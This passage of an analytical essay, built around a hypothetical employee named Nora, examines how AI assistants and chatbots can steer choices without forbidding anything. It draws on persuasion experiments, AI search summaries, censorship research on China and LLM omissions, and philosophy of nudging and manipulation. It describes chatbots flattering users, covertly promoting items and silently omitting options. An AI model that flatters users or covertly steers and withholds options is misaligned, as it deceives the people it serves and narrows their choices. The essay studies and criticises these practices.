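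The book study conflicts with these results less than it seems to. It estimated that labels caused a fall of 5.7 points, with a margin of error that runs from a slight rise to a fall of about 12. A 12-point fall would be close to 30 percent of the chatbot's effect above chance, so labels may have helped about as much as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did, though they are unlikely to have halved the effect.

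Warnings may also work better in politics because people who already hold a view can use a warning as a cue to defend it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got their strongest warning wrote and argued more. Someone looking for a novel has no position to defend. The label marks a book as sponsored but does not reveal that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the promotion. Nora is somewhere in between, since she has wishes of her own but came to the assistant because she was unsure.

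Warnings can also make people resist good advice. This happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where the chatbot was correcting economic misconceptions and most economists would endorse its advice. These experiments tested a warning that people saw in a single session, whereas Nora would see a label on her assistant every working day and might soon stop reading it.

### What happens over weeks and months?

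In most of these experiments, attentive, paid participants spent one session with one adviser. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and the political chatbots had no rival arguing the other side. Outside an experiment, Nora could ask a friend or a second chatbot, or lose interest and close the window. On the other hand, single-session experiments don't measure the effect of repeated advice.

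Some studies have followed up with participants to see whether the effects last. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the 2026 study five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement were still present after two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

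Studies of repeated exposure are rarer. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days. The longest test of steering is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In it, 3,160 registered voters first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

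Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation with other participants at the end. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy, yet 40 percent never encountered an argument about basic income. The arguments also had little effect on those who did encounter them. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were persuaded no more than the others. The chatbot's mentions of basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation,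 compared with 212 in the open version. Even this restrained effort had a downside for the company, since users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues infer that single-session experiments exaggerate the political danger. That seems right for politics, which users seldom bring up, but it is less reassuring about an adviser that people consult on the decision itself. Everyone in the book experiment had asked for a book, and Nora asks about courses and vacancies all the time, so her assistant would have frequent chances to influence her. It could also answer at length without seeming odd. But she has more at stake than someone choosing a free book, and so more reason to check its advice.

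None of these experiments followed people through months of advice meant to steer a decision in their own lives, such as which career to choose. So they can't show whether such advice leaves people with fewer options, or whether they would later regain any they lost.

### One answer instead of a list

A chatbot can also narrow a choice without arguing for anything, simply by leaving options out of its answer. A page of search results keeps alternatives in view, but a user given a single answer has to know enough to ask for them. The book experiment had a mild version of this, since a search returned 50 titles over five pages while each query by the chatbot returned five.

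People readily stop at the answer when a web search gives them an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI summary above the results. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They were also more likely to end their browsing on a page with a summary than on a page without one.

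Those figures could partly reflect the kinds of question that produce summaries, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the query. An experiment by Agarwal and Sen in early 2026 removes most of that doubt. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that randomly kept or removed Google's summaries. Over two weeks, a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches with no clicks by 34.5 percent. Clicks on sponsored links did not change, and users with summaries did not rate their searches as better or easier.

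Users who click fewer links may still learn about as many options, since a summary can mention several, perhaps including one they would have missed. Neither study tested what people knew afterwards. But the results show that whoever writes the summary decides most of what many users read. If Nora searched for ways into nursing and the summary described only a full-time degree, she might never learn that the college has an evening course.

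There could later be fewer alternatives, since websites depend on visitors. UCLA Anderson Review reports that *Business Insider* lost 55 percent of its visits from search between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. Google didn't launch its AI summaries until 2024, so they can't explain all of that loss.

### Leanings that nobody ordered

A single answer also reflects any bias the model has, whether or not its controller intended it. Flattery is the best-known example. A study described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* found that chatbots giving advice were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view. Participants who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

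Recognising flattery may not be enough to undo its effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an adviser whose goal is partly to make its user feel well off. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Egorov and Sonin derived this result mathematically and did not test it on people.

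Chatbots tend to favour whatever policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović questioned six chatbots. In one pair of questions, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. One chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. Across 28,800 responses, the chatbots supported a measure about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new.

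The gap is large given that the trade-off in each pair was the same, although some caution about change is reasonable because repealing a policy has its own costs and people may have planned around it. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, so a person who asked a second chatbot would often get an answer that leaned the same way.

An employer who wanted staff to stay would benefit from such a leaning without giving the chatbot any instruction. It is not known whether the leaning extends to career advice. The researchers found no clear sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating, and only a tentative sign in advice on cars, where the chatbots were more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric.

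## How does gradual narrowing differ from censorship?

Suppose Nora's employer wants to keep its claims staff for five years and is considering two policies. Under the first, which we'll assume is legal, the company announces that nobody may resign, blocks job sites on its computers and fines anyone who passes on a vacancy. Under the second, the company forbids nothing, but its AI assistant never brings up leaving. When Nora asks about training, it describes internal courses. When she asks about pay, it describes the next grade up. If she asks directly about nursing, it gives a short, accurate answer.

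Nora could still be processing claims in five years under either policy, but for different reasons.

| | A ban on leaving | Advice that never mentions leaving |
|---|---|---|
| What does Nora lose? | Permission to go, all at once | The idea of going, then perhaps the wish or the means |
| Can she notice? | Yes, from the first day | Only if she already knows what is missing |
| Whom can she blame? | Whoever announced the ban | Possibly nobody |
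| Will she resist? | Probably | Probably not |
| What would undo it? | Lifting the ban | A reminder, unless her qualification has expired or her tastes have changed |
| What does it cost the employer? | Enforcement, anger and bad publicity | Little money, but years of waiting for an uncertain result |

The answers in the table are guesses, since no study has compared two such policies. The closest evidence comes from China, where the government blocks some information and makes other information tedious to find, and from tests of chatbots on subjects the government restricts. This evidence supports some of the guesses and undermines others.

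### Fear, friction and flooding

In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, the political scientist Margaret Roberts sorted China's methods of censorship into three kinds. Fear works by threatening punishment, friction by making information harder to reach or spread, and flooding by distracting people or diluting what they read.

Nora's employer could fine her for sharing a vacancy (fear), make external job pages take a minute to load (friction), and send her 40 cheerful messages about internal careers in the week when the nursing college takes applications (flooding).

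Roberts defines censorship more broadly than the definition given earlier, which covers only blocking, removing and punishing. Much of what she calls friction and flooding would count as steering, with a government as the controller. She considers even the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China, to be friction, because people can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes this as a tax on information, made up of small inconveniences that are easy to explain away.

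Many people never notice the friction. According to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, Roberts found that only 30 percent of Chinese internet users knew the firewall existed and 5 percent had got past it. The table's account of who can notice is therefore too simple. People notice a ban if someone announces it or they run into it, but a blocked page may look like a bad connection. Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding both redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

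Censorship through fear can't be hidden in this way, because a punishment deters people only if they know about it. This visibility also makes it risky for a government. The same review reports Roberts's finding that people became more likely to keep posting about a topic after experiencing censorship of it.

### Changing the subject

Flooding leaves the unwanted information in place and surrounds it with other material. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied it using two years of leaked emails, published by an anonymous blogger, from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. Government employees had written social media posts posing as ordinary citizens, then emailed copies to the office to claim credit. The researchers extracted 43,757 of these posts.

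About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14 percent offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions, and almost none argued with anyone. Journalists and academics, including King and his colleagues, had generally assumed that such posts argued with the government's critics. The employees might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from social media accounts named in the emails. Of these, 51 percent were cheerleading and 6 percent were argument. The researchers extrapolated to the whole country and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

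The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the office sent an alert at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from events that could lead to street protests. They can't confirm the purpose of every burst, and they did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

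AI would make flooding much cheaper. The researchers looked for signs of automation and concluded that people had written every post, but a language model could now write them for very little. A recommender would not need fabricated posts, since it could fill a feed with real ones about something else. Distraction also gives the reader nothing to dispute. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and his colleagues, users rated a chatbot that slipped in arguments as slightly more biased. An assistant that answered Nora's question about nursing and then asked whether she had seen the new team leader's job might avoid even that slight suspicion of bias, though nobody has tested this.

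### Access that people don't use

Removing a block may not undo its effects. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some kept their usual censored internet, while the rest received 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the firewall. Some of the students with the tool also received four months of encouragement, including small incentives, to visit blocked Western news sites.

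Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on the blocked news sites. Cost was probably not the main barrier before the experiment, since similar tools were free or cost up to $25 a month.

Students who were encouraged to read foreign news continued to read it after the incentives ended, and about 23 percent of those newly exposed to it later paid to keep their access. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that the encouraged students were 42 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more sceptical of the government. In Chen and Yang's combined ranking of students' knowledge, attitudes and plans, access with encouragement moved the median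 student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

The news did not spread far beyond the people who read it. If one student was reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about that event correctly. In a simple simulation Chen and Yang built from these results, censorship remained effective when many more students got access without encouragement, but encouraging all of them eventually informed the whole student population.

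"The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?" concludes that censorship works partly by suppressing demand. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, that demand can grow once people have tried uncensored news. The experiment does not show why demand was low beforehand, and many people in countries with a free press also ignore foreign news.

Even so, lifting a ban may restore less than the table suggests. After five years without outside vacancies, Nora might not apply for anything on the day the ban ended. In that case the ban would have caused narrowing as well. The same problem could affect remedies for AI steering. A button marked "show me other options" might do little if users have no reason to press it. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look," and a few months of prompts to consult a rival assistant might do more.

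### When a block is sudden

People behave differently when they lose something they use every day. Chen and Yang cite a 2018 study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts of one such loss. The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Most Chinese users had been sharing ordinary photographs.

In a sample of 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China, Hobbs and Roberts found that the average number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after China blocked Instagram. The remaining 53 percent could post only by getting past the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts very roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block.

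Those people could now reach everything else the firewall blocked. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose to about six times the usual number. These users at first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

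Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It comes from habit, so it does not require anger at the censor. The block still achieved its presumed aim, since almost half of users gave up Instagram. They argue that the effect should be strongest when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace and evasion is unlikely to be punished. They contrast the Instagram block with the government's treatment of Google, whose services it slowed for years, perhaps to wean people off them, before blocking them outright in 2014. This comparison suggests that gradual loss provokes less evasion, but it is weak evidence because Hobbs and Roberts did not measure evasion during the Google slowdown and are guessing at the government's motive.

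If Nora's assistant suddenly refused all questions about careers, she might open another chatbot and end up reading about nursing. An assistant that drops one subject while remaining useful for everything else doesn't disrupt her habit of using it. But people can also start looking elsewhere for reasons unrelated to censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic led people to bypass censorship, and that those looking for news of the crisis also came across unrelated political information. A rumour of redundancies might similarly lead Nora to look beyond her assistant and come across other careers.

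### What a fluent answer leaves out

A user who finds a page blocked at least knows which page to look for elsewhere, but if a chatbot omits something, its answer may still seem complete. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that suppression by a chatbot is less obvious because the chatbot usually gives some reply, even if it is only an apology or false information. This most affects people who know too little about the subject to notice what is missing.

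Pan and Xu asked four language models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 percent of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time. The American models tested on accuracy gave completely inaccurate answers between 6 and 10 percent of the time.

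Some of the inaccurate answers were fluent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. A reader could easily recognise a refusal, but would need to know the subject already to notice what was wrong with either of these answers.

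In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had censored articles. Only 12 topics (1.9 percent) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11 percent), the topic's key words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Neither problem occurred with 20 less sensitive topics. Counting key words is a crude method, because an answer can discuss an event without naming it, but the results suggest that counting only errors and blank replies would miss most of the suppression.

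A model's response to a political request can depend on the country involved and the language used. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. In English, Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China and 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected more often, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

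The Chinese models also refused to help people organise more often than they refused to help them express an opinion, even in support of the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise pro-government activity and 24 percent of requests that only expressed pro-government views. A chatbot can therefore withhold practical help while still providing information. For example, Nora's assistant might discuss nursing at length but not help with the application form.

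Omission is harder to measure when nobody knows what a complete answer would contain. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used agreement among models as a substitute. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. If at least 80 percent of the models credited someone with an achievement or accused them of a crime, the researchers counted leaving it out as "soft censorship". By this measure, Western models omit things too. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9 percent of the relevant figures from one group of developed countries. A model from the Chinese company Baidu rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such details.

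The method has weaknesses. Shorter answers omit more, most of the models were Western, and a fact that nearly every model leaves out would not count as missing. Enough models agreed on a criminal accusation for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Agreement would be an even poorer guide in Nora's case, because agreement among chatbots can't show which careers an adviser ought to have mentioned to her.

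All these studies measured what models write, and none tested whether readers noticed when something was left out. The experiments on chatbots that promote books suggest that few would, since most people did not notice even open promotion.

### Who is responsible for a missing answer?

When a web page is blocked, someone has in principle decided to block it, but a chatbot may leave a sentence out of its answer without anyone having decided that it should. China's 2023 rules require companies to keep certain political content out of their AI services, which is an obvious explanation for Chinese models' refusals to answer. Pan and Xu found that, among the Chinese models, the one released before the rules took effect refused least often, which is consistent with this explanation. But they caution that their study doesn't establish the cause, and the models' training data may also contribute.

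Training data could explain why American models show some of the same patterns. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) summarises research in which major American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders but readily criticised democratic ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) reports on two studies of how China's controlled media may influence foreign models, and notes that neither shows Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies. If censors remove an event from a country's newspapers, a model trained on those newspapers may give little information about it, even if its developer opposes censorship.

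Omissions can also pass from one model to another. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model carry over to distilled models, which developers train on R1's output. A company could build a product on one of these models and pass on the restrictions without knowing about them. Removing the original rule would not remove the restrictions from models already in use.

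Nora would have similar trouble finding someone to blame. Her assistant might avoid the subject of leaving because a manager told it to, because staff gave higher ratings to reassuring answers, or because the model tends to favour existing arrangements. Only in the first case did someone decide to keep her. But hidden steering can sometimes be traced to the person behind it. The Zhanggong operation was secret, but it left thousands of emails naming the people involved. An instruction to an assistant is also a written record that an employee could leak.

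### What does control cost the controller?

Strict censorship can deprive a government of useful information. Research on China has found that officials often tolerate criticism, partly because they learn from it about corruption and failed policies, and concentrate on stopping people from organising. The Chinese models in the study by Liu and colleagues were less selective, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Most of these models could distinguish criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead, three of the four labelled such criticism correctly 95 percent of the time.

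Blunt restrictions also interfere with harmless activity. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Chen and Yang suggest that the government could disrupt VPNs more thoroughly but holds back because businesses depend on them.

Whoever controls an AI system can avoid some of the problems of open censorship by steering people instead. If an employer banned resignations, staff would hide their plans. But they would keep telling an AI assistant what they wanted if it answered politely while steering them away from leaving, and the employer could use what they said to decide whom to steer next.

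Steering often fails. A well-enforced ban would hold nearly everyone from the first day, while an ordinary nudge would hold few extra people and a stronger push might take years to work. In an emergency, a controller may therefore prefer a block even if it expects some people to evade it. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that the Chinese government reasoned this way in 2014, when it blocked Instagram as photographs of police using tear gas in Hong Kong were reaching the mainland through the app.

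### Is downranking censorship?

Some critics think the distinction between steering and censorship mostly helps the people in control. *From Narrative Bans to Design Tweaks*, by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American campaign group that opposes content moderation, argues that platforms are under pressure to replace bans with downranking. Bans on famous people made the news and caused a backlash. Someone whose post is downranked sees only that it "didn't get traction", so they have less to protest about. The group offers no measurements to support this account of how people react.

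Defenders of ranking point out that every list puts something last, so a low position is not censorship in itself. If Nora's assistant has a hundred vacancies and room for ten, it will leave out ninety whatever the employer wants. The Foundation for Freedom Online accepts that all algorithms do this. But this argument doesn't cover cases where someone lowers an item because they don't want people to see it.

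These cases differ in why the item is ranked low and whether a user who looks for it can still find it. If the nursing course is low because few claims processors click on it, that is ordinary ranking, though it may still narrow their options. If the employer lowers the course to keep its staff, it is steering them. If the course then disappears even from a search for its exact name, the employer has effectively removed it, which can fairly be called censorship. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts includes reordered search results among China's methods of censorship, and her example is of results that don't appear at all.

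The campaign group mainly objects to proposals for feeds that demote "toxic" posts. It has a point that users may not notice such changes, since most people in the reranking experiment by Piccardi and his colleagues noticed no effect on their experience. But the participants had consented, and the researchers selected posts for their hostility. To judge a similar rule on a real platform, one would need to know whether it demoted equally hostile posts from every side, and whether users could still find those posts or turn the rule off. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a post can be found, but they can rarely prove why it ranks low. Courts have begun to consider the separate question of whether hidden downranking breaks the law.

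### How much of the difference remains?

Censorship can be gradual, as the slowing of Google's services was, and it can work together with steering. Hobbs and Roberts note that the Chinese government encouraged domestic social networks as substitutes for the foreign ones it blocked, so that people had less reason to evade the firewall. Nora's employer could combine the two in stages. Once narrowing had made the assistant the place where everyone looked for work, the company could block outside job sites and few people would notice.

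The remaining difference is what happens when a person tries to take the option. Under a ban, Nora knows she wants to leave but meets a barrier or a penalty if she tries. If the assistant just never mentions the option, she could leave if she tried, at least until her qualification expired or the course closed, but she may never try. A ban also takes effect on a particular day, so other people can learn about it and object together. The assistant's omissions are spread over thousands of private conversations, and each member of staff might think that nursing hadn't come up.

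Neither difference proves that hidden narrowing provokes less resistance. The Instagram study had no comparison group that lost the service slowly. Chen and Yang varied access and encouragement, but not whether students could see the censorship. A direct test would randomly assign people an assistant that openly refuses to discuss some options, one that silently omits them, or one that does neither. It would run for months and record how often people complained, searched elsewhere or switched to a rival. Then the researchers would tell everyone what had happened and measure their reactions again.

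That last step matters because people can't complain about an omission they haven't discovered, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that they wouldn't mind. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the promotion, but very little was at stake. If Nora learned after five years that her employer had told the assistant to leave out other careers, she might be angrier than she would have been about an open ban.

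## What is wrong with steering if nothing is forbidden?

If Nora complained that the assistant had left out other careers, her employer could reply that nobody stopped her from leaving, that the assistant had to mention something and never lied to her, and that she says she likes her job. Philosophers have argued about replies like this since Thaler and Sunstein's book appeared in 2008, though at first they mostly discussed governments and cafeterias.

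### The case for steering

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension scheme needs a rule for people who never fill in the form. Since the arrangement will influence people anyway, it may as well help them. A nudge also leaves every option in place, so people who dislike it can ignore it. Thaler and Sunstein judge whether a nudge helps by what the person wants, not what the planner wants. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) explains that many employees would like to save more for retirement but face so many plans that they never join one. Enrolling them by default helps them save as they wanted to.

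The same reasoning could justify some career advice. Suppose Nora has told the assistant that she wants to train as a nurse, and she has missed the college's application deadline two years in a row. If the assistant showed her the form at the right time, it would be steering her, and she would probably be grateful.

Her employer can't use all of this defence, because it is steering her for its own benefit. Sunstein himself rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups, and says that officials should be open and avoid manipulation. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that by setting these conditions, Sunstein concedes that nothing is acceptable merely because it is a nudge. Somebody has to judge each nudge by its purpose and context, as with any other policy.

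The employer also can't defend the steering by saying that some steering is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers that defence with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, having to put some vacancy first doesn't excuse the assistant's order being chosen to keep Nora.

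Koralus also questions how much steering is unavoidable. Sunstein counts even a gust of wind or a full moon as choice architecture, which Koralus compares to calling uncharted rainforest garden design. Wordings that reliably change people's choices are hard to find, so for many decisions a range of equivalent wordings would give much the same result. Sunstein's case is stronger for defaults. A form without a default has to force everyone to answer, and Koralus accepts that people lack the attention to actively make every choice they face.

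The freedom to choose otherwise is worth less when the arrangement adapts to the chooser, as a hypernudge does. Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, points out that people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it, just as someone hammering attends to the nail and not the hammer. One of his examples, from research by Calo and Rosenblat, is Uber's map for drivers, which used colours to show where fares were rising and figures to show by how much. In October 2015 the company removed the figures and kept the colours, so the map still drew drivers toward the red areas without showing what they would earn there.

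Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge be easy to avoid also applies to one nudge at a time, whereas small pushes can add up over the years. They may not always add up, and the eight-week political experiment by Velez and his colleagues found no sign that they did. But anyone who defends steering on the grounds that a single prompt is easy to ignore can't just assume that they won't.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

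In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking what was affecting them. On their view, secrecy matters because people can allow for influences they know about. If a manager begs Nora to stay, she can weigh the request and the manager's motives. If the assistant waits until she is worried about money to mention a statistic about failed businesses, she weighs the statistic but doesn't allow for the timing.

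Companies may already be able to target people in this way. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could.

Only some nudges are manipulative by this definition. A nutrition label isn't, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, though Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit might justify it. Listing internal vacancies first looks much like the food case, but with less to justify it.

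Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, someone competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, and doesn't hide why. An employer could be just as open with Nora by having the assistant tell her every day how badly her team would cope without her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fallback position, on which only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the rival in Klenk's second example is open about that too.

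Manipulation is harder to define if it doesn't have to be secret. Klenk points out that secrecy neatly separated manipulation from coercion. Without it, a critic has to explain what is wrong with open influence that someone goes along with willingly, or how it differs from coercion if they don't. Klenk had proposed that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent to whether their methods show the other person good reasons.

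Klenk's account fits AI systems better in one respect than that of Susser and colleagues, which requires an intention. If a chatbot learns from staff ratings to talk people out of leaving, it may be impossible to find anyone who intended that. The training still matches Klenk's description, since it favours whatever earns the rating, whether or not it gives the user good reasons. But Klenk's account may cover too much. A shop that plays pleasant music is also indifferent to its customers' reasons, and most people would hesitate to call that manipulation.

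The book experiment is another reason not to base the whole objection to steering on secrecy. Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, though they revealed only part of what it was doing.

In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser and his co-authors argue that manipulation's deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life, because it subverts their power to decide. Klenk and Hancock object in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs to test for it. Nora might have stayed for her own reasons, ones she would stand by after learning everything. I think most people would say her employer had still wronged her, much as a liar does wrong even when nobody believes the lie.

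### Power that nobody uses

Now suppose that the assistant gives Nora excellent advice. Her employer could rewrite its instructions at any time but never has. Nobody has manipulated her, yet the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she is not fully free. He calls his view republican, after an old tradition of political thought. On this view, someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere in your choices and you don't control that power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him.

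Interference is not always domination. Schmidt uses Pettit's example of someone who gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet and can get it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes, but on the owner's terms. Control also doesn't require constant effort, since a rider who leaves the reins slack because the horse is going the right way is still in control.

Schmidt asks whether a government's power to nudge dominates its citizens. Critics argue that it must, because people can't control what they can't see. He replies that the power is controlled if two safeguards are in place, transparency and democratic control. For transparency, the government should publish the kinds of nudge it uses and its reasons, so that a watchful person could recognise a particular case with reasonable effort. Schmidt thinks it would be unfair to ask for more, since few people could explain how car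 safety rules or drug approvals affect what they can buy. He also thinks openness is worth having even if it makes some nudges weaker. Democratic control includes elections, but also courts, regulators and campaign groups that can challenge a nudge after it starts.

Private companies usually provide neither safeguard. Schmidt therefore concludes that people who fear domination should often want more public nudging, to replace, regulate or counteract the private kind. A government could require stricter default privacy settings, for example, or add traffic-light labels to food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

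By Schmidt's test, the employer's power over Nora is uncontrolled, because the staff haven't seen the assistant's instructions and have no say in them. Publishing the instructions would help, and so would giving a works council or union the right to change them. Schmidt mentions such bodies as a form of local control over nudges.

Personalisation makes this remedy harder to apply. Koralus argues that people who all see the same pre-ticked box can discuss it and object together. When each person gets a different nudge, all they have in common may be a notice that the system contains nudges, which he thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Schmidt had counted personalisation as an advantage because people could choose which defaults applied to them. The two positions are compatible, since Koralus has in mind settings that someone else picks.

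A sceptic might object that the idea of domination covers too much, since Nora's friends could mislead her too, and that she can always consult a different chatbot. Being able to switch does reduce the employer's power, provided she has some reason to look elsewhere. Schmidt also considers the objection that nudging is too weak to count as domination, and replies that it can add up if it reaches into many areas of life. This reply is more convincing when the steering is stronger, and a persuasive chatbot steers people far more strongly than a government letter does.

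### If she no longer wants to leave

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether the satisfaction of people's wants is a good measure of how well off they are. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by that measure he is no worse off for being unable to reach them. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is available without the person deciding to change them.

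People also drop ambitions for good reasons, so Elster suggested checking whether the change reverses. People tend to keep what they have learned from experience, whereas an adaptive preference may fade once the option returns. Her employer could have the assistant describe the nursing course fairly for a few months and see whether her interest revived. If it did, that would be good evidence of adaptation. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because a preference that began as adaptation could have become a habit.

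Not every adaptive preference is a loss. Most contented adults have adjusted to something they couldn't have, and the philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that such preferences can be rational if the person endorses them on reflection. That seems right, but Nora's reflection would have to include the fact that her employer had arranged what she heard. Even if she still endorsed her preference, she would have lost something, because her tastes may change again, and while she is content she has no reason to object if the college closes the course.

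Political scientists met a similar problem when studying power. Around 1960, Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way in city decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also keep a question from coming up. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a college policy, then sits through the meeting in silence. Nobody outvoted him, so someone studying only decisions would conclude that nobody had used power over him. An assistant that never raises the subject of leaving has a similar effect, though on a private decision.

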